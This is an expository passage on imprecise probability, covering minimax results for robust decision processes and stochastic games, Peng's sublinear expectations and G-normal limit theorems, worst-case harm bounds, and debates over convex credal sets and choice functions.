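Site A has worst-case harm 0.6 and site B has 0.7, so a controller who must commit to a site can guarantee harm of at most 0.6 by choosing A. If the adversary fixed the probability p first and the controller knew it, harm would be the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is at most 0.5. A verifier who uses 0.5 when the controller must commit first will certify a bound that is too low. If the controller instead flips a fair coin to pick the site, and p cannot depend on the result, expected harm is 0.5 whatever p is, so the two orders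 give the same value.

The minimax theorem explains when this happens. Let K be a compact convex set of harm functions and C a credal set on finitely many outcomes. Then

min over h in K of max over p in C of E_p(h) = max over p in C of min over h in K of E_p(h).

In 1928, John von Neumann proved the case of two players who mix finitely many options. The general statement follows from the correspondence between sets and functionals. Let U be the upper expectation of C and v the left-hand side. Because U is sublinear, the random variables f with U(f) < 0 form a convex open set N. No function h − v with h in K belongs to N. Since K is convex, a linear functional ℓ separates N from these functions, with ℓ(f) ≤ 0 for every f in N and ℓ(h − v) ≥ 0 for every h in K. N contains every random variable that is negative at all outcomes, so after scaling, ℓ is the expected value under some distribution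 p.

This p must belong to C. Otherwise some f would have E_p(f) > U(f), and subtracting from f a constant between these two numbers would give a member of N with positive expected value. So E_p(h) ≥ v for every h in K, and the right-hand side is at least v. It cannot be greater, because moving second is never worse for a player than moving first.

The proof uses the convexity of both sets. Without a coin, the controller has only two harm functions, which produces the gap between 0.6 and 0.5. A gap also appears if the controller has a coin but the probability of a flood at A is known to be either exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.6. The value is then the larger of 0.3 and 0.4 if the adversary moves first, and still 0.5 if the controller does. The two-point set has the same upper expectation as the whole interval, so the upper expectation determines the controller-first value but not the adversary-first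 value. The controller-first value is never lower than the adversary-first value, so it is the safe one to report when the order is uncertain.

In Lloyd Shapley's original stochastic games, from 1953, both players choose at once in each state, possibly at random, and the minimax theorem gives that state a value. A robust decision process takes this form when its credal sets link different actions, as with the two doors, exactly one of which has a trap. The adversary must then choose the transition probabilities without seeing which action the controller has randomly drawn.

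### Robust decision processes as games

If each state and action has its own credal set, a robust decision process is a turn-based game. After the controller picks action a in state s, the game moves to an added state where the adversary picks an extreme point of the credal set C(s, a), and chance then draws the next state from that distribution. The game and the decision process have the same value because an expected value over a closed convex set is largest at an extreme point. Any discount factor γ applies once per full round, not once per move. The construction requires each credal set to have finitely many extreme points, though there may be very many.

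The opposite translation turns any simple stochastic game into an interval Markov decision process of almost the same size. A state where the adversary chooses among several next states becomes a state with a single action, whose credal set contains all distributions over those next states, so each next state has a probability between 0 and 1. The controller's states keep their actions, and each chance state gets a set with one distribution. In the coin game, the adversary's choice after heads becomes one action that gives heads and tails probability q each and the edge 1 − 2q, where q is anywhere between ⅓ and ½.

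*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which the two theories can match: identical definitions, exact reductions that preserve values and solutions, and analogies that fail under identifiable conditions. The translations above are exact reductions. One analogy fails when players learn independently, each treating the other as part of a fixed environment. Each player's environment changes as the other learns, so convergence guarantees for a single decision process no longer apply.

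### How hard simple stochastic games are in December 2026

The question "is the value at most c?" is in both NP and co-NP, because memoryless strategies for the two players serve as short proofs, as they did for discounted robust decision processes. It is also at least as hard as solving mean-payoff games, where two players compete over a long-run average without chance moves, because Zwick and Paterson, in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, reduce those games to simple stochastic games in polynomial time. Parity games in turn reduce to mean-payoff games. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024), in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, reduce all of these games in polynomial time to deciding whether a semidefinite program has a solution. This does not settle the games' complexity, because no polynomial-time algorithm is known for semidefinite feasibility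 in general.

Researchers found a quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games in 2017, but their methods did not extend to mean-payoff games. For stochastic games, the best general algorithms were randomised, with an expected running time of roughly 2^√n for n states. In July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* still gave sharper bounds of this subexponential type. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, released that October, improved the best upper bounds for both mean-payoff and stochastic games to quasipolynomial.

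Quasipolynomial time is still not polynomial time. Ignoring constants, the older type of bound, 2 to the power √n, equals a typical quasipolynomial bound, n to the power log₂ n, at 65,536 states. Below that, except in very small games, the older bound is lower. The new result therefore matters more for theory than for the models that current tools can handle.

No polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games is known. A proof that none exists would show that P differs from NP, because the problem is in NP. Fortnow (2026) observes in *Open No More* that none of the October results brings that question closer to an answer.

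## What do Peng's sublinear expectations say about sums and diffusions?

Many small harms add up when a system runs for a long time. Classical probability theory describes such sums with the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem, which assume that the steps are independent and all follow the same distribution. Shige Peng proved versions of both theorems in which each step may follow any distribution in a set, and the distribution may change from step to step.

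Peng starts with a space of random variables and a functional U on it that obeys the four rules for upper expectations, then defines everything else from U. For example, the distribution of a random variable X is the functional that sends each test function φ to U(φ(X)), where test functions are continuous and their slopes grow no faster than a power of |x|. The representation theorem then supplies a set of ordinary distributions, but the definitions don't depend on it. Peng needs to start from U because, as *G-Brownian Motion and Dynamic Risk Measure under Volatility Uncertainty* explains, the theory of the diffusions described below cannot rest on one given probability space.

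In one of Peng's examples, a banker fills a box with 100 balls, of which some are white, equally many are black, and the rest are yellow. A player knows only that there are between 20 and 25 white balls. Let X be 1 for a white ball, −1 for a black one and 0 for a yellow one, and let p be the chance of a ball that is not yellow, so p is between 0.4 and 0.5. Then

U(φ(X)) = maximum over p of [ (p/2) × (φ(1) + φ(−1)) + (1 − p) × φ(0) ].

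For every p, X has mean 0 and variance p. Peng says that such a variable has variance uncertainty but no mean uncertainty.

### Identical distribution and independence

Two random variables X and Y are identically distributed if U(φ(X)) = U(φ(Y)) for every test function φ. This is weaker than the classical condition. Draws from two boxes are identically distributed if the banker fills both within the same limits, even if one box has 20 white balls and the other has 25. Peng remarks that identically distributed X and Y must have the same set of possible distributions, but only the closed convex hulls of their sets must be the same, since a set and its closed convex hull give the same upper expectations.

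Y is independent from X if, for every test function φ of two variables,

U(φ(X, Y)) = U(ψ(X)), where ψ(x) = U(φ(x, Y)).

The right-hand side is the backward recursion for a two-step tree, so the matching set of joint distributions is rectangular. Learning X does not change the set of distributions available for Y, but an adversary may choose from that set after seeing X. The coin with a fixed but unknown bias, from the section on multi-step bounds, fails this condition because the first toss gives information about the second.

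The order of the draws matters. Suppose X and Y are two draws from the banker's boxes, and consider the upper expectation of X·Y². If Y is independent from X, the banker fills the second box after seeing the first ball, and sets the variance of Y to 0.5 after a white ball and 0.4 after a black one. The upper expectation is the largest value of (p/2) × 0.5 − (p/2) × 0.4, which is 0.025 at p = 0.5. If instead X is independent from Y, the banker fills the box for X after seeing Y. X has mean 0 whatever the banker does, so the upper expectation is 0.

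Classical independence is symmetric because it uses a single distribution, so there is none to choose. Peng's version suits quantities that occur in a known order, with Y after X.

### Averages and the maximal distribution

Let Y₁, Y₂, … be identically distributed, with each one independent from those before it. Let m and M be the smallest and largest means, so M = U(Y₁) and m = −U(−Y₁). Peng's law of large numbers states that, for every continuous φ that grows at most linearly,

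U(φ((Y₁ + … + Yₙ)/n)) → maximum of φ(v) over v between m and M.

The limit, called the maximal distribution on the interval from m to M, is the upper expectation over all point masses in that interval. The adversary decides where in the interval the average settles. In the classical theorem, m = M, so the average settles at one number.

In the three-outcome system, the mean harm per run lies between 0.1 and 0.77. After many runs, the average harm is almost certain to be below any given number above 0.77, but the theorem allows every value in the interval. The variance of harm is at most 4.74 over the credal set, so by Chebyshev's inequality the upper probability that the average of n runs exceeds 0.8 is at most 4.74/(n × 0.03²), which is about 0.053 for 100,000 runs.

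Song (2022) shows in *A Strong Law of Large Numbers under Sublinear Expectations* that, under every distribution in the set, the distance from the running average to the interval tends to 0 with probability 1, provided that some moment of order above 1 is finite. If the set is also weakly compact, then for each v in the interval, some distribution in the set makes the average converge to v. To build such a distribution, the adversary picks M when the average of the means chosen so far is below v and m when it is above v. After n steps, the average of the chosen means is within (M − m)/n of v.

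The target v may even depend on early outcomes. An adversary could make the average harm converge to 0.1 if the first run is safe and to 0.77 otherwise. So a verifier who sees an average harm of 0.1 over a million runs cannot conclude that the next million will be as good without evidence that the distribution stays the same.

### The central limit theorem and the G-heat equation

Now let X₁, X₂, … be identically distributed, each independent from those before it, with no mean uncertainty and mean 0. Their variance ranges from s² = −U(−X₁²) to S² = U(X₁²). Peng's central limit theorem says that

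U(φ((X₁ + … + Xₙ)/√n)) → U(φ(X)),

where X is a G-normal random variable. Its defining property is that if X′ is a copy of X that is independent from X, then aX + bX′ has the same distribution as √(a² + b²)·X for all a, b ≥ 0. Ordinary centred normal variables also have this property.

We can compute the distribution of X from a differential equation. Let u(t, x) = U(φ(x + √t·X)). The defining property lets us split a period t + δ into a first part δ and a remaining part t, so

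u(t + δ, x) = U(u(t, x + √δ·X)) ≈ u(t, x) + (δ/2) × U(u_xx·X²),

where u_xx is the second derivative in x. The first-order term vanishes because X has no mean uncertainty. If u_xx is positive, the last expectation is S²·u_xx, and if it is negative, it is s²·u_xx. This gives the G-heat equation

u_t = G(u_xx), where G(a) = S²a/2 for a ≥ 0 and G(a) = s²a/2 for a < 0,

with starting values u(0, x) = φ(x). When s = S, this is the ordinary heat equation, whose solution is an average over a normal distribution.

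The proof of the theorem follows the solution along the partial sums. Let V(t, x) solve the equation backwards in time from the final values φ, and let Sᵢ be the sum of the first i variables divided by √n. At each step, time advances by 1/n and the sum moves by Xᵢ₊₁/√n. A Taylor expansion shows that V changes by about

V_t/n + V_x·Xᵢ₊₁/√n + V_xx·Xᵢ₊₁²/(2n).

The middle term has upper and lower expectation 0, so removing it does not change the upper expectation of the sum. The remaining terms have upper expectation (V_t + G(V_xx))/n, which is 0 by the equation. Because the steps are independent, we can evaluate them one at a time, from last to first, so the main terms contribute nothing.

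Peng bounds the remaining error, which comes from the expansion, using a theorem of Nikolai Krylov's about equations of this type. If s is positive, the theorem shows that V_t and V_xx are Hölder continuous. For V_xx, this means that its values at points x and y differ by at most a constant times |x − y|ᵃ, for some exponent a between 0 and 1. Each step then has an error of order 1/n^(1 + a/2), so n steps have a total error of order 1/n^(a/2), which tends to 0. Since V may not be smooth at the final time, Peng places that time slightly after the last step. If s = 0, Peng adds a small amount of ordinary normal noise to each variable and lets the noise shrink.

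A more general theorem by Peng combines the two limits by adding the scaled sum of the Xᵢ to the average of the Yᵢ. Li and Hu (2025), in *Limit theorems under nonlinear expectations dominated by sublinear expectations*, extend it to functionals that need not be sublinear, such as convex ones with penalties. They show that when n copies of one variable are only rescaled, the function G in the limit equation is positively homogeneous, and it is sublinear if the functional is convex. For averages, this means that only distributions with penalty 0 matter in the limit. An adversary who uses a penalised distribution in a fixed share of the steps incurs a total penalty proportional to n, which eventually exceeds any gain in a bounded harm function.

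### Computing with the G-normal law

If φ is convex, so is u(t, ·) at every later time. The equation then always uses S², and U(φ(X)) is the ordinary expected value of φ(X) under a normal distribution with variance S². Since x², x⁴ and |x| are convex, U(X²) = S², U(X⁴) = 3S⁴ and U(|X|) = S × √(2/π). For concave φ, the variance is s² instead.

For other functions, no single normal distribution is enough. Let s = 1 and S = 2. Every normal distribution with mean 0 gives probability 1/2 to the event X ≤ 0. Peng, Yang and Yao (2018), in *Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, solve the equation for events of the form X ≤ x. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, the upper probability is

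- (2S/(S + s)) × Φ(x/S) for x ≤ 0,
- 1 − (2s/(S + s)) × Φ(−x/s) for x > 0.

At x = 0 this is S/(S + s) = 2/3. We can check the formula from its slope in x, which is a bump that is wide to the left of 0 and narrow to the right. The second derivative is therefore positive on the left, where the equation uses S, and negative on the right, where it uses s. Each half solves the heat equation with its own variance, and the halves have the same height at 0.

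The adversary makes the path end below 0 with probability 2/3 by switching the volatility, the standard deviation over one unit of time. While the path is above 0, the adversary uses volatility 2 to give it the best chance of returning. While the path is below 0, the adversary uses volatility 1 to give it the best chance of staying there. The mean of the final value is still 0, because final values above 0 are on average twice as far from 0 as those below.

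Two draws from the banker's boxes are enough to show the effect. Let harm be 1 if more white balls than black ones appear. If p is fixed, the probability of harm is p(1 − p) + p²/4, which is at most 0.3125. A banker who can refill the box starts with p = 0.5. After a white ball, the banker lowers p to 0.4 to make a black ball less likely, and the probability of harm is then 0.8. After a yellow ball, p stays at 0.5 and the probability is 0.25. The total probability of harm is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325.

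The tails matter more for safety. For s = 1 and S = 2, the upper probability of a value of −4 or less is 4/3 × Φ(−2), or about 0.030, while the widest normal distribution gives 0.023. A verifier who replaces the uncertain variance with its upper limit gets correct bounds for convex harm functions but underestimates the probability of extreme values, by a quarter in this example and by nearly half when s is close to 0.

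As x varies, the formula above traces out a distribution function that belongs to no member of the set, since its mean is about −0.8 and every member has mean 0. Each x has its own worst distribution. In *Responsive Distribution of G-normal Random Variables*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) call the worst distribution of the final value for a given φ the "responsive distribution" of φ. It arises when the volatility is S wherever u_xx is positive or zero and s wherever it is negative. They compute it on a tree in which the path moves up, moves down or stays put at each step, as with the banker's balls. A backward pass finds the upper expectation and the worst volatility at each node, and a forward pass then carries the probability through the tree. They prove that both passes converge, and argue that sampling from a G-normal variable makes sense only once φ is fixed.

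Fu and Lang (2026), in *Energy Detection for Cognitive Radio with Distributional Uncertainty and Signal Variety*, warn against reading the G-normal law as a normal law with unknown variance. U(φ(X)) is at least the largest expected value of φ(X) over the normal distributions, and it can be strictly larger. For example, U(X³) is positive when s < S, though every centred normal distribution has third moment 0. If the banker filled one box and never changed it, the sum of many draws would be close to a normal variable with one unknown variance, and the probability of a sum below 0 would approach 1/2. When the banker refills the box, the upper probability of a sum below 0 approaches 0.53.

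Peng, Yang and Yao also tried the formula on financial data. They predicted daily value-at-risk for the NASDAQ and S&P 500 indices, and report that the share of days on which losses exceeded the prediction was closer to its target than with standard models. However, they chose the length of the estimation window to make this share match the target, then tested it on the same series, which weakens this evidence. For a third index, the CSI 300, no reasonable window length worked.

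### G-Brownian motion

Ordinary Brownian motion is a random continuous path whose movements over separate periods are independent and normal. A G-Brownian motion B starts at 0, and its movement over any period of length t is independent from the earlier path and distributed like √t·X, where X is G-normal. Peng constructs it on the space of continuous paths. For a random variable that depends on the path's movements over finitely many periods, he replaces these movements with scaled G-normal variables, each independent from the earlier ones, and evaluates U step by step from the last period to the first. Taking limits extends this functional, called the G-expectation, to many more random variables. Its conditional versions satisfy the law of iterated expectations by construction.

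G-Brownian motion arises under fairly general conditions. Peng proves that a process B is a G-Brownian motion if it starts at 0, it has no mean uncertainty, its increments over equal periods are identically distributed, each increment is independent from the past, and U(|B_t|³)/t tends to 0 as t does.

For an ordinary Brownian motion with volatility σ, the sum of the squared increments up to time t converges to σ²t as the time steps shrink. This limit is called the quadratic variation. For G-Brownian motion it is uncertain, and Peng shows that it has the maximal distribution on the interval from s²t to S²t.

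The set of distributions behind the G-expectation comes from letting an adversary control the volatility θ of a process driven by an ordinary Brownian motion W. The volatility may depend on the path so far but must stay between s and S. Each strategy determines a distribution over paths, that of the stochastic integral ∫θ dW. The G-expectation of a bounded continuous function of the path is the least upper bound of its expected values over all these distributions. Denis, Hu and Peng proved that the closure of this set of distributions is weakly compact.

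Any two different constant volatilities give mutually singular distributions, meaning some set of paths has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. For example, the quadratic variation at time 1 is almost surely 1 with volatility 1 and 4 with volatility 2. Since there are uncountably many volatilities between 1 and 2, no single reference distribution can dominate all the corresponding distributions. An observer who sees the path up to now can calculate the past volatility, but this does not reveal the future volatility.

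### Convergence rates

A limit theorem gives a useful bound after n steps only if we know how far the n-step value is from the limit. Peng's proof gives an error of order 1/n^(a/2), where a is an exponent that the theory of the equation does not specify. Song later adapted Stein's method, a classical way to measure how close a distribution is to the normal one, and also obtained a rate with an unspecified exponent below 1/2. Krylov proved a rate of 1/n^(1/6) for test functions with bounded slope and variables with a finite third moment, even when the lower variance is 0.

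Song (2026), in *A Berry–Esseen Bound of Order (1+log n)/√n for Peng's Central Limit Theorem*, comes close to the classical rate of 1/√n in one dimension. Suppose that s is positive, that m₃ = U(|X₁|³) is finite, and that φ is bounded with slope at most L. Then the difference between the two sides of the central limit theorem is at most

(L/√n) × (2A·m₃·log n + 2S), where A = 4S²/(πs⁴).

The proof replaces the variables with G-normal ones, one at a time. The error from each replacement depends on how fast u_xx varies with x with time t remaining, a rate that Song proves is at most A·L/t. Adding up these errors amounts to integrating 1/t from 1/n to 1, which gives the logarithm. The last replacement, where t would be 0, needs a separate estimate, which gives the term 2S.

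For the banker's box, s² = 0.4, S² = 0.5 and m₃ = 0.5, so A is about 3.98. With L = 1, the error is at most 0.38 after 10,000 draws and 0.056 after a million. The standard deviation of the scaled sum is at most 0.71, so the bound of 0.38 is of little use. For 10,000 draws, running the backward recursion exactly is better, and it requires computing about 100 million values. The limit theorem is more helpful when n is too large for the recursion, or when only the variances are known and not the full set of distributions.

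These rates do not apply directly to events, because the indicator of an event jumps. A verifier can replace the indicator with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance d just before the threshold. The ramp has slope 1/d, which multiplies the theorem's error by 1/d, and replacing the indicator adds an error proportional to d. With the best choice of d, the total error is on the order of the square root of Song's bound, or roughly 1/n^(1/4).

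### Bounding harm over many steps

Suppose the three-outcome system runs 10,000 times, and an adversary can choose any distribution from the credal set before each run. The worst-case expected total harm is exactly 10,000 × 0.77 = 7,700, which follows from the recursion without any limit theorem. The limit theorems matter for questions about the spread, such as how likely the total is to exceed 8,135.

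The mean harm is uncertain, so to apply the central limit theorem we subtract from each run's harm its mean under the distribution the adversary has just chosen. The remainders have mean 0 and a variance between 0.09 and 4.74, and the total harm is at most 7,700 plus their sum. The upper probability that this sum exceeds 435 is approximately a G-normal tail with s = 0.3 and S = 2.18, which is 1.76 × Φ(−2), or about 0.04. Chebyshev's inequality only shows that it is at most 0.25.

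The figure of 0.04 is an estimate, not a guaranteed value. Song's formula divides by s⁴, and s is small here, so its error bound after 10,000 runs is in the thousands.

Because each run is independent from the earlier ones and exponentials are positive, the upper expectation of exp(λ × total harm) over n runs is exactly U(exp(λh))ⁿ for any λ > 0. For λ = 0.009, U(exp(λh)) is about 1.00715, the value at the fourth corner in the original table. Markov's inequality then bounds the upper probability that total harm exceeds 8,135 by 1.00715^10,000 × exp(−0.009 × 8,135), or about 0.14. The verifier evaluates U once, and the bound holds for every strategy of the adversary. An adversary who always uses the distribution with mean 0.77 exceeds 8,135 with probability about 0.02, so the worst-case probability lies between about 0.02 and 0.14.

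The same kind of certificate works for diffusions. If a smooth bounded function W satisfies W_t ≥ G(W_xx) and starts at or above φ, then W(1, 0) ≥ U(φ(X)). A person can check this by differentiating W, without solving the G-heat equation. Fu and Lang use a bound of this type, from earlier work, for a radio receiver that adds up squared samples to detect whether a licensed transmitter is active. With S fixed, let φ(x) = exp(−βx²/(2S²)) for some β > 0. Then

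W(t, x) = (1 + βt)^(−r) × exp(−βx²/(2(1 + βt)S²)), with r = s²/(2S²),

meets both conditions, so U(φ(X)) is at most (1 + β)^(−r). If s = 0, then r = 0 and the bound is 1, which is exact, because the adversary can set the volatility to 0 and leave the path where it started.

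## What does an upper expectation fail to record about a set of distributions?

Peng starts from a functional, so the representation theorem can always supply a closed convex set of distributions. A set based on evidence may be neither closed nor convex. Suppose two experts give an event A the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and we know that one of them is right. Then 0.5 is not a candidate, but the upper expectation is the same as if every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 were. This is because, with finitely many outcomes, a set and its closed convex hull always have the same upper expectation.

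Sets of distributions with the same upper expectation can differ in other respects, just as the programs "fair" and "unfair" had the same event probabilities but different upper expectations.

### Which answers the hull can change

A verifier usually checks whether every distribution in a set C has some property. If the distributions with the property form a closed convex set, the answer is the same for C and its closed convex hull, because any closed convex set that contains C also contains the hull. Otherwise, the answers differ at least when C is the set of all distributions with the property.

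| Question about every distribution in C | Can the hull change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Is expected harm at most c? | no |
| Is the probability of an event at most c? | no |
| Given an event of positive probability, is expected harm at most c? | no |
| Is the variance of harm at least c? | no |
| Is the variance of harm at most c? | yes |
| Are two given events independent? | yes |
| Is at least one other option better than this one? | yes |

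The first two properties are linear in the distribution, so each defines a half-space.

### Conditional harm

Expected harm given an event B is a ratio, E_p(1_B·h)/p(B), where 1_B is the indicator of B. If p(B) is positive, the ratio is at most c exactly when

E_p(1_B·(h − c)) ≤ 0,

which is linear in p. The bound therefore holds for every p in C exactly when U(1_B·(h − c)) ≤ 0.

Suppose the lower probability of B is b > 0. Raising c by d then lowers U(1_B·(h − c)) by at least b·d, because U(f − d·1_B) ≤ U(f) + U(−d·1_B) = U(f) − b·d. So exactly one c makes this upper expectation 0, and that c is the worst-case expected harm given B. Walley calls this the generalised Bayes rule.

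In the three-outcome system, let B be "minor or severe", which has probability at least 0.1. If m and s are the indicators of "minor" and "severe", then 1_B·(h − 4) = 6s − 3m. The limits P(severe) ≤ 0.05 and P(minor) ≥ 0.1 give

U(6s − 3m) ≤ 6 × 0.05 − 3 × 0.1 = 0,

so expected harm given a fault is at most 4. The distribution with P(minor) = 0.1 and P(severe) = 0.05 attains this bound. The distribution with the worst overall harm, 0.77, gives only 0.77/0.32, or about 2.4. Dividing 0.77 by the smallest probability of a fault, 0.1, gives a correct but loose bound of 7.7.

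Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, notes that conditioning every member of a convex set on an event B also gives a convex set, unless all members give B probability 0. This is because the conditional distribution of a mixture is a mixture of its components' conditional distributions, with more weight on components that give B higher probability.

That exception matters for verification because, if every member gives B probability 0, then U(1_B·(h − c)) = 0 for every c, even c = 0. A verifier who checked only the inequality would certify that a fault does no harm, without any evidence about what happens after one. The set of gambles that a person accepts can contain more information in this case. The gamble 1_B·(c − h) has expected value 0 for every c, but the person may accept it for c = 5 and refuse it for c = 1. Miranda therefore ranks sets of desirable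 gambles as more informative than credal sets.

### Variance, independence and shared parameters

Suppose that a batch of parts is either entirely sound or entirely defective, and harm is 1 if a part is defective and 0 otherwise. Harm is certain to be 0 under the first distribution and 1 under the second, so its variance is 0 under both. The convex hull of these two distributions also contains the distribution that gives each case probability 1/2, under which harm has variance 1/4.

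The upper expectation U still gives a valid upper bound on variance. For any number z, the variance of h under p is at most E_p((h − z)²), and so at most U((h − z)²). With z = 1/2, this bound is 1/4 for the batch. By the minimax theorem, minimizing the bound over z gives the largest variance over the convex hull, which may be well above the largest variance over the original set. Conditional value-at-risk has the same problem, since it can be higher for a mixture than for any of the distributions mixed.

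The gap can be large when many events share one unknown parameter. Suppose a coin with a fixed but unknown bias p between 0.1 and 0.9 is tossed 100 times. The variance of the number of heads is 100p(1 − p), which is at most 25. The hull also contains an equal mixture of the biases 0.1 and 0.9. Under this mixture, the number of heads is usually near 10 or near 90, and its variance is 1,609. The upper expectation is the same whether the bias is fixed or drawn at random. Expected harm over the hull is still exact, unlike expected harm over the larger rectangular set in the two-toss example.

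Mixing distributions can also destroy independence. The lecture notes *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* give an example of Richard Jeffrey's with two binary variables that are independent under each of two distributions. Each variable is 0 with probability 1/3 under one distribution and 2/3 under the other. In an equal mixture, each is 0 with probability 1/2, but both are 0 with probability 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence requires.

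### Two bets and a sure payment

The two experts above give A the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a person can choose a bet that pays 1 if A happens, a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't, or a sure payment of 0.6. The bet against A is best under the first expert's probability and the bet on A is best under the second's, each with expected value 0.8. The sure payment is best only when P(A) is between 0.4 and 0.6. The convex hull contains distributions with these probabilities, but neither expert's distribution is one of them.

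Whether this matters depends on the decision rule:

- **Maximin**, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of taking the largest lower expectation, picks the sure payment for both the two-member set and the hull.
- **Maximality** rejects an option f only if a single other option g is better under every distribution, which means L(g − f) > 0. It rejects nothing here, for either set.
- **E-admissibility**, Levi's rule, keeps an option if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. It rejects the sure payment for the two-member set but keeps it for the hull.

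A verifier can apply maximin and maximality using only the upper expectation, but not E-admissibility. The upper expectation is also not enough to prove some safety claims. If the two bets represent backup systems that fail when their bets lose, then under either expert at least one backup has a failure probability of at most 0.2. This is false in the hull, where each backup may fail with probability 0.5, and the hull has the same upper expectation as the two experts, so the upper expectation alone can't prove the claim.

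E-admissibility differs from maximality even for convex sets. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, let P(A) be anything from 0.25 to 0.75 and lower the sure payment to 0.4. Neither bet beats 0.4 under every distribution, so maximality keeps all three options. But under each distribution at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more, so E-admissibility rejects the payment. A coin flip between the bets is worth 0.5 whatever P(A) is, so it beats the payment. More generally, David Pearce proved in 1984 that if an option is best under no distribution at all, some random mixture of the other options does better in every outcome.

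### The argument against convexity

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane object that convexity can make a pointless purchase look reasonable. A doctor must choose between treatment 1, which works only if the patient is not allergic, and treatment 2, which works only if the patient is. Success is worth 1. Expert 1 assigns probability 0.4 to an allergy and 0.2 to sunshine, while Expert 2 assigns 0.6 and 0.8. Both experts regard the allergy and the weather as independent. The doctor can also pay 0.01 to let the weather decide, using treatment 2 if it is sunny and treatment 1 if it is cloudy.

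| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Weather decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Equal mixture | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Both experts reject the third option, but it is best under the mixture. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that a theory of imprecise probability should allow nonconvex sets. They point out that Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin, Walley's maximality and Levi's E-admissibility all require convexity.

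The third option is valuable because the weather is evidence about the experts. Expert 2 considers sunshine four times as likely as expert 1 does, so a sunny day raises expert 2's weight in the mixture from 1/2 to 4/5, and the probability of an allergy from 0.5 to 0.56. If both experts gave sunshine the same probability, the two events would be independent under every mixture and the third option would never be best. The objection therefore applies only when the probabilities of both events are in doubt.

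The example also depends on the doctor choosing a complete plan in advance. Seidenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that if the doctor can instead choose a treatment now or pay to see the weather first, the rules they endorse for such sequential problems rule out paying, whether or not the set is convex. They believe Levi would agree.

### Replies in defence of convexity

Levi defends convexity as part of suspending judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his view that mixtures of two conflicting distributions "have all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", so someone who has not yet resolved the conflict should not exclude them. The appendix describes the reasons for favouring linear averages as unclear, and notes that such averages may violate independence judgements that both sides share.

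In a later paper, *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi argues that a person cannot move from one exact probability judgement to another without begging the question unless they first adopt a state that rules out neither. This is a good reason to keep both experts' distributions, but it supports keeping the mixtures only if they are also serious candidates. Mixtures are serious candidates for a person who may settle on a compromise between two opinions, but not for an engineer who knows that a batch is all sound or all defective, because no intermediate case can be true.

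De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, examine the principle behind the weather example, which is that if an event E is irrelevant to F, nobody should pay any positive price, however small, to let E decide between two bets on F. They prove that for a person who applies maximality to a credal set, the principle can hold only if P(F) has a single exact value or E is practically certain to happen or not to happen. More generally, suppose a person thinks that some uncertain event, such as a coin flip in Ghent, is irrelevant in this sense to what Seidenfeld will have for breakfast. De Bock and de Cooman prove that, under mild conditions, this person must use E-admissibility for all bets on the breakfast.

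A conclusion this strong from such an ordinary belief may count against the principle, and at least one of the two doubts it, asking why a person who cannot rank two bets must think a plan using both is worse than one of them. The earlier flood example suggests that the plan need not be worse. There, letting a fair coin choose the backup site lowered the worst-case expected harm, so a cautious controller would pay a small amount for the coin even though it reveals nothing about the flood. The principle is persuasive for someone who only wants an option that is best under some candidate distribution, but it conflicts with minimising worst-case expected harm.

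### Choice functions

A choice function takes any finite set of options and returns those that a person does not reject. With E-admissibility, it records the whole set of distributions, convex or not. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove this with a test for each distribution p. Suppose p gives every outcome a positive probability, and let r be the smallest of these probabilities. The options are a sure payment of r and, for each outcome j, a bet that pays r/p(j) if j occurs. Every option has expected value r under p. Any other distribution q gives some outcome a higher probability than p does, so the bet on that outcome is worth more than r under q. The person therefore keeps the sure payment exactly when p belongs to the set. For p = (1/2, 1/2), the options are a sure 0.5 and two bets that pay 1. The person rejects the sure payment if the set contains only the two experts' distributions, but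 keeps it if the set is their convex hull.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also give axioms for choice functions. Under one, adding options cannot make a rejected option acceptable. Under another, the mixing axiom, an option rejected when random mixtures are available must also be rejected when they are not. Maximality violates the mixing axiom because it rejects the sure 0.4 only when the coin flip between the bets is available.

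De Bock and de Cooman (2018), in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions*, base choice functions on desirable gambles, which are gambles that a person strictly prefers to receiving nothing. A list of desirable gambles can express that two gambles are both desirable, but not that at least one of them is, without specifying which. They therefore record sets of gambles that each contain at least one desirable member. A person rejects an option u exactly when the gambles v − u, for the other options v, form such a set.

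Their axioms follow from simple facts about desirable gambles. For example, zero is not desirable, and the sum of two desirable gambles is. So if two sets each contain a desirable gamble, at least one sum of a member of the first and a member of the second must be desirable. They prove that every collection of gamble sets that satisfies the axioms comes from a family of ordinary sets of desirable gambles. A gamble set belongs to the collection exactly when it shares a member with every set in the family.

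De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, adds a continuity condition, called Archimedeanity, and obtains representations in terms of expectations:

| Conditions | What represents the choices |
|---|---|
| Archimedean | a set of lower expectations, so a collection of credal sets |
| Archimedean and mixing | a set of distributions, with E-admissibility |
| Archimedean and determined by pairwise choices | a set of distributions, with maximality |
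| all three | a single distribution |

The sets need not be closed. De Bock gives the example of a person who is sure only that a coin is unfair, so the probability of heads can be anything except 1/2. The closure of this set contains every distribution, so the upper expectation is the same as for someone who knows nothing about the coin. The two people's choice functions differ, because the person who believes the coin is unfair rejects a sure 0.5 when the other options are a bet that pays 1 on heads and a bet that pays 1 on tails.

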